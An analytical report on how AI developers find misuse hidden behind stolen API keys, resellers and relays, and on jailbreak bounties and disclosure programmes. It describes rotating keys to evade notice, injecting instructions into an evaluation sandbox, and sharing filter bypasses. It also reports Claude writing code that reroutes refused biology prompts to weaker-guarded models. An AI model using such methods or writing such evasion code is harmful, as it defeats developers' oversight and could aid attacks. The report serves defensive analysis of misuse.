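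This hacktivist hid their identity and the keys but wanted the results to be seen. With Claude's help, they built a search engine called "fafsearch", loaded it with tens of millions of rows from their own thefts and older leaks, and published it on the dark web. Visitors could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

The owners of the keys could have noticed first, since they knew which usage was theirs, but rotating between keys makes this harder. Suppose the campaign used $300 worth of Claude a day. On a single key whose owner normally spent $100 a day, the bill would quadruple. Spread evenly over 30 such keys, the same work would add 10% to each bill, which an owner might mistake for ordinary growth.

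Anthropic had a better chance than the keys' owners of seeing the whole campaign, because it received the requests made with all of the keys. A search across accounts could reveal that several unrelated customers had suddenly taken an interest in the same political party's servers. Using several keys may therefore have made the hacktivist more conspicuous to Anthropic, even though it hid them from each owner, provided that Anthropic compared accounts and had kept the conversations. Anthropic evidently had a detailed record of at least some of the work, because it could describe how the hacktivist wrote and tested the WordPress exploit within one session.

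Victims who spotted the intrusions themselves would have had little reason to suspect that Claude was involved, and would have been even less likely to know whose key the hacktivist had used. They might have found the backdoor left on one website, the backups infected so that restoring them would let the attacker back in, or the script added to a media outlet's site to collect details of thousands of readers' browsers.

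Anthropic disrupted the campaign, but it is unclear whether its own systems detected it first or someone reported it. Some of the owners may already have replaced their keys before the disruption.

### Three weeks on one victim's key

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, one of whom claimed to have collected bug bounties from companies they had extorted, stole AI keys during several intrusions and switched to using them for their own work. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit organisation.

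The affiliates work fast enough that three weeks is a long time for them. In one case, they used a single stolen developer token, a credential similar to an API key, to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

The owner of the key may have had little evidence that anything was wrong. Anthropic says the attackers took keys from the software suppliers of the organisations they were attacking, so an owner could lose a key without anyone entering its own network. In that case, its best clue would have been usage it did not recognise. Even if the retail chain detected the break-in, it could not have known about the key.

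Anthropic could see the stolen key and what the thieves did with it, and some of that work was distinctive. A French-speaking affiliate known as frkoo continued to build a shop for stolen payment cards, hosted at a web address that imitated the French national police. A stolen key keeps the thief's name out of the billing records, but using it for a long-running personal project makes the traffic easy to recognise. frkoo also carelessly exposed the address of one of their own servers.

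Anthropic says that it detected and banned accounts associated with the affiliates, and that it worked with the authorities, industry partners and victims. This does not explain why use of that key ended after three weeks. The owner may have replaced it, Anthropic may have blocked it, or the thieves may have found a better one.

Replacing a stolen key does not necessarily end an attacker's access. The affiliates also created new credentials inside their victims' systems, including keys for cloud services, so they could keep their access after the victims changed the old ones. frkoo also had a large supply of replacement credentials. Ten rented servers downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for secrets that programmers had left in the code.

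### GTG-50020 and the unreleased model

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, used to attack hotel-booking and financial technology companies. In one intrusion, the actor copied about 26 gigabytes of data and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The actor then turned to the AI industry.

The first AI company GTG-50020 stole keys from had an automated system for running evaluations in a sandbox. The actor inserted malicious instructions into the system and obtained the sandbox's credentials, including keys for several AI providers. GTG-50020 had been using their own keys until then, but switched to the stolen ones and continued attacking both the company and unrelated targets, so the company was probably paying for part of the attack on itself.

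This company owned the key and was also a victim, so it was in the best position to notice. It could have seen credentials leaking from its sandbox, or found charges for work that its staff had not done. If the actor's earlier keys belonged to an Anthropic account, Anthropic could have seen the same operation stop on one account and resume on another. But the stolen keys came from several providers, so Anthropic may have seen only part of what the actor did with them.

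GTG-50020 next attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, using the method that had worked before, with small changes. That left little time for anyone to investigate. But because the attacks were so similar, a quick warning from the first company might still have protected some of the others.

The actor said it wanted to use a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. An unreleased model might have been more capable than the public ones, or less well guarded. The actor tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. Anthropic says the actor never got into Anthropic's own systems and that every key involved came from a customer. Anthropic disrupted this operation too, though either Anthropic or one of the companies under attack could have noticed it first.

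### Why a ban may miss the finder

Developers usually take enforcement action against the account holder. On Azure, Microsoft emails the customer once reviewers have confirmed a certain amount of abuse, and the customer can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access. Microsoft's terms make customers responsible for controlling who uses the service.

This procedure makes sense when the customer is responsible for the abuse or knows who is. If a thief is using the customer's key, the customer may know nothing about the abuse. The email may still alert them to the theft, so they can replace the key, but neither the customer nor the sender learns who the thief was.

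Suppose a finder has ten stolen keys, uses one at a time, and loses each after three weeks. The developer would need 30 weeks to exhaust the supply, even if the finder stole no more. In the earlier payoff model, the finder cares how long the misuse capability lasts, and closing one account does little to shorten that. Blocking the method itself would work better because it affects the finder whichever key they use.

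Investigators trying to find the person need clues that stay the same when the key changes, such as the language, targets, software or network address. Anthropic published network addresses for all three groups. Such clues can show that one actor is behind several accounts, but they may not reveal who that actor is. The public still knows GTG-50029 only as a French-speaking hacktivist, although Anthropic may have told the authorities more.

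### How Microsoft identified members of Storm-2139

Microsoft got further with a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's history of the case, its AI incident team learned on a Friday in July 2024 that somebody was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The date was probably 26 July, since the complaint places the discovery late in the month. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

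Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote the tools, the providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and the users made images with them. Requests passed through a proxy before they reached Azure, so Microsoft could see the prompts and a customer's key, but not who had typed the prompts.

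Masada said in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the group had collected credentials from public websites, but Microsoft's amended complaint says that the exact source of some keys is unknown.

The users found ways to get past the image filters and shared them with one another. Their software reported when a filter had rejected a prompt, which helped them work out what the filter was blocking. They had no reason to tell Microsoft, but the prompts were in its records, so it could learn how the filters had failed without knowing who the users were. Microsoft then changed its safeguards to stop these methods.

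Microsoft went to court to find the people involved, suing ten unidentified defendants in December 2024 (on the 19th, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*). The court let Microsoft seize a website the network relied on, redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators, and gather evidence more quickly than usual. Microsoft announced the case on 10 January 2025, when the filings became public.

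The network's members reacted by blaming each other. They speculated on message boards about who the defendants were, and one anonymous post said a member called "Fiz" had leaked a real name through code-hosting services. Several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. On 27 February 2025, about seven months after the discovery, Microsoft named four alleged creators and providers, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

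Microsoft had less success identifying the users. The amended complaint lists seven, four by alias and three only by country. According to one of the emailed tips, a single proxy had more than 3,500 users. That figure may be exaggerated, but if it is roughly right, most of the people who used the stolen keys remained unidentified.

The lawsuit worked partly because Storm-2139 was a business with suppliers, customers and rivals who could inform on one another. GTG-50029 apparently acted alone, so a similar lawsuit would have put fewer people under pressure to talk.

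## Biological research routed through hidden intermediaries

Some people hide from a model's developer by paying an intermediary for access rather than stealing a key. This happened in some of the five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, in which scientists used Claude for research that could also have supported biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm.

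### A blocked request and the platform behind it

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property, which can lead to better vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. This combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application.

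Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to language models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform sent their traffic through the United States to get around the regional block and used a service with zero data retention to hide the content.

The platform's developers used Claude to help build it, but they did so through grey-market resellers and fake accounts that did not have zero data retention. They described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's blocks. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned so much about a platform designed to leave no records, but the accounts its developers used are the most likely source.

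When Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model to keep its customers happy. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not name that model or say whether it answered.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

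The operator also changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models. A test run before each update failed if prompts that Claude normally rejects still reached Claude. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The change also made the platform harder to monitor, because Anthropic had discovered it through a blocked request and fewer such requests would now reach Anthropic.

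The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit the written results, which described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function. That description may have been accurate, or the writers may have chosen it to avoid the classifier. Anthropic infers from the documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

### Weeks of help from weaker models

In May 2026, Anthropic discovered another researcher, who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. This research could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also cause a laboratory accident or show someone how to create a dangerous strain. The researcher connected through a rented server in the United States and used a privacy-focused email service with an automatically generated username.

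The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, getting help with the scientific literature, study plans, data analysis and writing. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Classifiers on the stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical, and sees the case as evidence that its safeguards push such users towards less capable models.

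That is a fair reading, but the researcher still got weeks of help with a project that Anthropic considers dangerous enough to block on its stronger models. The protection also depends on the weakest models staying weak. If a future model in that class can do what today's strongest models can, it will need similar safeguards.

Anthropic believes the research plan was at a very early stage, although the researcher's group probably had samples of the virus. Gounder writes that the scientist spent weeks trying to turn bird flu into a strain that spreads more easily between people. That claim goes further than Anthropic's evidence, which shows only planning and analysis.

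### A grant application in an hour

A scientific user was also among the more than a dozen customers of the reseller's relay. This customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The draft took about an hour and included the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and contingency plans. Although the customer had hidden behind a reseller, the application described where the work would happen, a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities.

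The project aimed to weaken a virus to understand how it evades the immune system, so the classifier did not block the request. Anthropic considered the same knowledge equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to evade immunity. Even a careful reader can confuse the two purposes. Gounder describes the project as an attempt to make the viruses better at evading immune defences, which is nearly the opposite of what the application proposed.

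### Two toxin projects

The last two cases involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of animal venoms and build software for designing related molecules. The stated goal was to develop painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the molecules might also have worked as incapacitating agents. The other researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme.

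That second researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude's help and told it to describe a bacterial toxin and viral proteins only vaguely. This would have kept people reading the reports from identifying the toxin and proteins, but not Anthropic, which could see the conversations. The researcher may have wanted to hide a weapons project, or just to keep rival laboratories from learning what the team was working on.

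Anthropic's classifier mostly let both projects proceed. Anthropic had designed it mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons, but these researchers were working on new compounds. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 because the users had evaded its regional restrictions.

### Why a filter cannot read intent

The people in these cases hid their location, their identity and sometimes the purpose of their work. Hiding their location is weak evidence of bad intent, since anyone in a blocked country has to do so to use Claude. An AI and biosecurity expert who spoke anonymously to Gounder said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as their American and European colleagues.

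Attempts to hide the purpose are more worrying, but the evidence of them is ambiguous. The vague reports and the emphasis on loss of function both have plausible innocent explanations. Even the developer who described the rerouting code as a remedy for excessive refusals may have believed that description.

A classifier that sees only requests can tell harmful users from harmless ones only if they ask for different things. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

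odds of harm after a request = odds before × (chance that a harmful user makes it ÷ chance that a harmless user makes it).

Suppose that one in 1,000 virologists using a model is malicious, and that malicious and harmless virologists are equally likely to ask for help with a particular grant application. The request is then not evidence of intent. If investigators also find something ten times as common among malicious virologists, such as a suspicious source of funding, the chance that this virologist is malicious rises to about 1%. A 1% chance may justify refusing to help when the possible harm is a pandemic, but it would not justify accusing the scientist of building a weapon.

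Anthropic took a similar view. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon. He still found it concerning that a military institution was doing this kind of research.

Outside experts disagreed about how worrying the cases were. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine from the cases whether the research had any link to a weapons programme. He would want to know about the researchers' publications, funding and institutions, and any other evidence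 that the country had such a programme. He also noted that the US military studies infectious diseases to protect its troops.

Koblentz's view fits the published evidence better. Weber may have good reasons for suspicion that are not in the report, but Anthropic's account doesn't establish that any of the scientists were developing weapons. The wider worry is still reasonable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

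### What open malice reveals about a user

Anthropic's claim that open malice often marks an unsophisticated user has a historical basis. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, who became its first deputy director and defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. If scientists in a similar programme used Claude, many could honestly say that they meant no harm, so even a classifier that recognised every lie would miss them.

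The claim implies that the most serious cases will look like ordinary science, but most research that looks like ordinary science really is ordinary. No one openly stated malicious intent in any of the five cases, which is what we would expect whether the scientists were capable weapons developers or harmless researchers. The claim therefore gives investigators a good reason to look beyond obvious threats, but it can't help them decide whether a particular scientist is dangerous.

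The published cases are probably not the best-hidden ones. The chikungunya applicants described their controversial work openly enough to set off a classifier, and the relay shared proxies with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. A more careful group might have avoided leaving either clue.

The most capable users may avoid Claude altogether. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) discusses a separate report on 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The law firm notes that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers. The chikungunya platform was already sending some of its biology prompts elsewhere.

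### The 30-day sweep

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. It considered most of them ordinary civilian science and said some had notable dual-use potential, meaning they could serve both good and harmful purposes. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not identify the projects or say how many had this potential.

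The sweep shows that many of the people who get past Anthropic's regional restrictions are doing ordinary research. This supports Koblentz's suggestion that some of the scientists in the five cases may just have wanted the best tools available.

The number 35 can't be turned into a yearly total, because a search of the next 30 days might find many of the same projects. It is probably an undercount for the period, since investigators could not search conversations that weren't stored and would have missed scientists who hid their institution well. Anthropic also didn't say how much biological research it found from other institutions, so there is nothing to compare the number with.

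The public can't check how Anthropic sorted the projects either. One user of X, quoted by The National (2026), complained that nobody could verify Anthropic's claims. The company has a reason to withhold the scientists' names, but it could probably publish how many projects had dual-use potential without exposing anybody.

### Keeping records for the strongest models

Anthropic concluded that protecting its most useful biological capabilities would require storing data and knowing more about users and their institutions. It had introduced its 30-day retention rule for its strongest models in June 2026, the month after it discovered the chikungunya platform.

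Under Anthropic's terms as of November 2026, the rule applies to versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, on every platform that offers them. Records may be kept longer than 30 days if a safety investigation or the law requires it. A company that normally has zero data retention must set up a workspace with retention to use these models, but can keep its other workspaces as they are.

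Anthropic hopes to use the stored records to catch not only large campaigns but also somebody who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt to find one that works. The variations are easy to recognise together, even though each might look like an ordinary question.

However, the rule would not have applied to any of the five biological cases, because none involved a Fable or Mythos model. It does not cover Opus 5, which drafted the orthopoxvirus application, or the two models that helped the bird flu researcher. Eligible customers can still use these models without retention, so a platform like the chikungunya one could continue to use older models without leaving records. The rule will therefore be most useful against future misuse of stronger models.

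Businesses objected to the rule on privacy grounds. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule initially overrode companies' zero-retention agreements, with no way to opt out. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. Some customers told Anthropic they would have to notify all their clients and change contracts before another company could hold their data. Others had to follow strict rules about who could read legal documents or reports on drug safety.

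Anthropic announced its compromise less than three months after introducing the rule. Customers can store the monitoring data and review the warnings themselves. The automated checks include a search for attempts to develop offensive biological capabilities. Under OpenAI's compromise, customers could keep their data on their own systems or have OpenAI store it under encryption keys the customers controlled, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

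The 30-day rule remains the default, although Willing describes Anthropic's change as a reversal. The temporary exception for eligible customers covers only the Fable models and the customers' internal business applications, but some companies that build products on Claude may extend the exception to their own business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. Such extensions need particularly careful checks, because the chikungunya platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. If such a platform qualified as a customer under the new system, the warnings about its users would go to its operator.

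### Access for vetted scientists

Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that it could safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to trusted users. A developer that knows who is asking and why does not have to judge each request by its wording alone. Weber also favours this approach and told Volz it was imperative to keep the most capable models from researchers in Russia, China and North Korea.

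OpenAI asks applicants for its biology programme to prove their identity and organisational affiliation. Their research must fit their institution's mission, and OpenAI may ask for more documents. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company also considers the institution's biosafety and security controls.

Much of the burden of the safeguards falls on legitimate biologists who lack vetted access. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that rerouted almost all biology queries to Opus 5. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers. In August, Anthropic changed the classifier, which reduced this rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable could then help more with everyday health questions, clinical work and education, but questions about virology, toxicology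 and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology.

Rerouting these questions doesn't prevent all misuse, since Opus 5 could still write the orthopoxvirus application. Rerouting also burdens researchers developing vaccines and drugs. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

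Anthropic began offering biologists a way around the restrictions that summer. In late August, it said it was working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and that it had enrolled the first participants. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers can now apply for advanced capabilities through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

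These programmes will not cover everyone with a good reason to use the models. OpenAI's special access programme is only for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, which probably leaves out many small laboratories. Scientists in blocked countries may have no legitimate way to get access, even if they study diseases that are common where they live. Some of them will presumably keep using resellers.

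Vetting could still make hidden users easier to judge. If most legitimate biologists can get access openly, a biologist who uses a fake account is more suspicious than one who has no other choice. This works only where scientists can qualify for access. Vetting also can't rule out a programme like Biopreparat, whose researchers could have supplied real names and affiliations and a purpose they sincerely believed in.

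The remedies would also work better if other developers adopted them, since the chikungunya platform could send a refused prompt to a more permissive model. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases but noted that its efforts were voluntary. In comments quoted by Gounder, he said no US government policy required developers to evaluate their models for biological risks to national security.

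## Finders who report: bounties, disclosure programmes and public posts

The biologists who reached Claude through intermediaries had no reason to tell Anthropic how they had got its help. Other people look for weaknesses in models to report them, for money, for credit or out of concern. Developers should learn of these weaknesses much sooner, as long as the finder knows where to send a report and the developer wants to receive it.

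### Anthropic's public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking its new safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company trained them on artificial examples of allowed and forbidden content. An earlier version had resisted 183 people who spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to break it for a reward of up to $15,000. But that version refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic wanted to know whether a more practical one would also resist attack.

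Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic was mainly looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on all the questions, because someone with one would not need a new trick for each step of making a weapon. An automatic grader compared each answer with one from an unprotected model to check whether it was detailed enough to pass.

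Anthropic counted 339 participants in its jailbreak challenge, who spent about 3,700 hours on it, an average of 11 hours each. The same number passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who tried and failed it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had a technique that Anthropic considered borderline. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

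Anthropic offered no money at first. On the third day, it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid $55,000, because it also rewarded the two successful participants who had won neither prize. The total was about $15 per hour that participants spent on the challenge, and nearly all of them earned nothing. A contest is therefore a cheap way to get a lot of testing, but only from people who enjoy it or can afford to work unpaid.

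Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the week so that participants had a fixed target. Afterwards, it corrected errors in the grader, which had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and re-graded the two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth. It described the successful strategies in general terms and promised to use them in later versions, but did not list which ones it had blocked. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published that May, adds that its bounties and other tests had revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had found effective remedies for them.

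### Finding somebody who wants the report

Outside a contest, a finder first has to work out where to send a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that make AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Among companies that build the models, only 8% lacked one. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. They also found that many AI researchers did not know about the reporting systems run by OpenAI and Anthropic.

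The company may also not want reports of jailbreaks. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, 11 mentioned jailbreaks and only three accepted reports of them. Google said it excluded jailbreaks from its main programme because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. The first reason makes sense in ordinary software security, where the user is usually the person who needs protection. It is less convincing when the user means to harm somebody else. Google does have a separate channel for reports about harmful content, so the exclusion does not mean that it ignores jailbreaks.

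OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Its public bounty, opened in March 2026, covers safety problems that do not count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026), including ways to hijack another person's AI agent and ways to evade account bans. Many of the people in the threat reports would like to know these methods. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through private campaigns on particular harms.

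One of these campaigns, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offered $25,000 to the first person who could get the model to answer five biosafety questions with a single jailbreak. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and raised the reward to $50,000, still well below the $90,000 that the criminal in the earlier example would want. OpenAI's bug bounty pays more for some other discoveries. Exceptional critical findings can earn up to $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

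Anthropic has gradually widened the range of reports it accepts. In spring 2025, it offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). That May, it also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks seen on public forums, if the jailbreaks could draw out information about biological threats. Anyone can submit one through Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* form. Anthropic hoped its bounty would bring in jailbreaks that might otherwise have been "unreported, sold, or otherwise shared". In 2026, it added a way to report jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It has also closed its separate programme for disclosing security flaws and now directs finders to its bug bounty.

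### Confidentiality and legal protection

Participants in OpenAI's biology programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the April version covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. This keeps a working jailbreak away from malicious users while OpenAI fixes it. But it presumably also stops the finder from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness, and it prevents outsiders from judging how well the safeguards held up. OpenAI gave no results when it made the programme permanent. Anthropic's public challenge is more informative because the company published both its failures and its successes.

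Nine of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow some public disclosure, but only three accept anonymous reports. Anonymity would matter most to someone who found a flaw while breaking the rules, since a signed report could lead to a ban or prosecution.

An honest researcher may also worry about legal trouble, because testing a safeguard can involve doing what the company forbids. Some companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the programme's rules. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and in 18% of the rest. The policies that mentioned AI flaws were also more likely to set clear deadlines for answering reports (65% compared with 31%).

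A company's promise of safe harbour can't remove every risk. If a model produces sexual images of children, a researcher who keeps them as evidence may be committing a crime, even if the images are artificial. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems included guidance on this. A safe harbour is also of little use to a criminal who has already used a discovery against real victims.

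### Deciding how serious a find is, and fixing it

Once a report arrives, the developer has to reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the finder accessed the model, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. The forms have between seven and 53 fields. A long form saves the developer time but may discourage finders from reporting.

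Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The scores determine a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0, regardless of the other criteria. Anthropic's staff can raise the final level but not lower it.

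The scale gives a public technique the full score for how easily attackers can obtain it, and gives zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A technique that takes months of specialist work to discover can also get zero. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict how many attackers will find it, but it could underrate a technique that one determined group already has. Staff could then raise the level, but only if they knew about the group.

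Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers in its biological safeguards within days to weeks of learning about a jailbreak, depending on the threat. In one method, a model generates many variations on the reported jailbreak, and Anthropic trains a classifier to block them. This works better against close variants of the original than against different techniques. One honest report can therefore help Anthropic block similar jailbreaks that malicious users have kept secret, although a criminal's unusual jailbreak would probably still work.

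### Telling other developers

The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A finder who wants every affected company to know must therefore fill in a different form for each one. If the finder reports to only one, the others may remain exposed.

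Longpre and colleagues built a common reporting system called FLARE-AI. It asks a few questions to classify the flaw and requires only six answers, though a finder can fill in up to 30 fields. The finder can then download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. The system does not store reports by default, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

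OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave advice on the design, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports through it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The design depends on the finder choosing to tell several developers, so it would not help if a developer learned of a flaw through its own investigation and kept quiet.

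Since Longpre and colleagues consulted their experts in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly added rewards and new ways to report, which help finders more than they help other developers. Anthropic's severity scale might encourage sharing, since companies that used the same scale could at least agree on which jailbreaks were urgent. Anthropic is still drafting the scale with its partners in Project Glasswing.

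### Hobbyists and what happened to their posts

Many finders skip the official channels and post their discoveries publicly. Many did so in the first months after ChatGPT's release. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed included research scientists, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. They took ideas from one another's prompts and carefully credited each other. One refused credit for a popular post because it mostly collected other people's examples. A few enthusiasts kept large public collections of jailbreaks, which the models' developers also used.

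Jailbreak prompts posted online could circulate for months. *Do Anything Now* traced 1,405 such prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 and sorted them into 131 families with similar wording. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts and circulated for an average of 42 days, while the larger ones lasted an average of 208 days. One highly effective prompt had been online for more than 240 days.

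These figures don't show how long the prompts kept working, because nobody has to delete a prompt when it stops working. The study's main tests of OpenAI's models can't show this either, because they used versions from March 2023. When the researchers tried the version of ChatGPT released that November, 71% of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time. OpenAI had evidently acted against them, although reworded versions often still worked.

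The researchers also reported their findings to OpenAI, three other model developers and FlowGPT, a website that hosted many of the prompts. When the researchers submitted their paper, only one developer, not OpenAI, had acknowledged the report. A developer may therefore act without replying, and a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether anyone has read the report.

Some hobbyists did not want the developer to know about their jailbreaks. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from the chat service Discord to Reddit, and the people sharing it had asked others not to post it on public platforms, to avoid detection. Hobbyists who only want to go on using a jailbreak for fun can thus have the same reason as criminals to keep it secret.

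Developers now look for such posts more actively. In May 2025, Anthropic said it was working with outside companies to monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. This monitoring could uncover methods that criminals sell to one another, but not methods that a finder has told nobody about.

### A public jailbreak of Fable 5

Even when a developer learns of a post quickly, it may not agree that there is anything to fix. Within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posted what appeared to be forbidden answers from the model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated this as proof that users had got past the model's protection against cyberattacks. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic disagreed, saying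 that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that others contained only general information that was already public.

Anthropic could compare the posts with its own records, so its claim about where the answers came from deserves some weight. But it had an interest in playing down the episode, and outsiders could not check its records. Under its later severity scale, the deciding question would be whether the answers gave an attacker anything new. If they didn't, the jailbreak would get level 0, however widely people shared it.

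Other known jailbreaks received less attention. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, describes tests by 0DIN, a company that pays for reports of flaws in AI systems. 0DIN tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on Fable 5 on the day of release, and 11 worked. In the same kind of test, 91 had worked on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7.

The decline suggests that Anthropic has been closing off known methods from one model to the next. But Fable 5's count is probably too low, because Anthropic suspended access to the model before 0DIN had finished. 0DIN also sells a tool for this kind of testing, so it benefits if companies worry about old jailbreaks. Hall does not say how harmful the 11 were or whether Anthropic already knew about them. If Anthropic did know, that was not enough to stop them from working on a new model.

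### What honest finders are likely to miss

In some ways, volunteers have an easier job than malicious users. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 challenge learned immediately from a grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while somebody making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also notes that in real use it could investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and change the classifiers during an attack. Volunteers may therefore find jailbreaks that a criminal would give up on or lose access to before they became useful.

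But getting eight answers is a small part of making a weapon. Anthropic says AI models could add to the risk mostly by helping with long processes that take repeated interactions. A volunteer who spends 11 hours on a contest can't learn whether a model would be useful for months of laboratory work. The bird flu researcher had weeks of advice from Claude and probably had colleagues with samples of the virus. A volunteer without a laboratory could get the same advice but couldn't test it.

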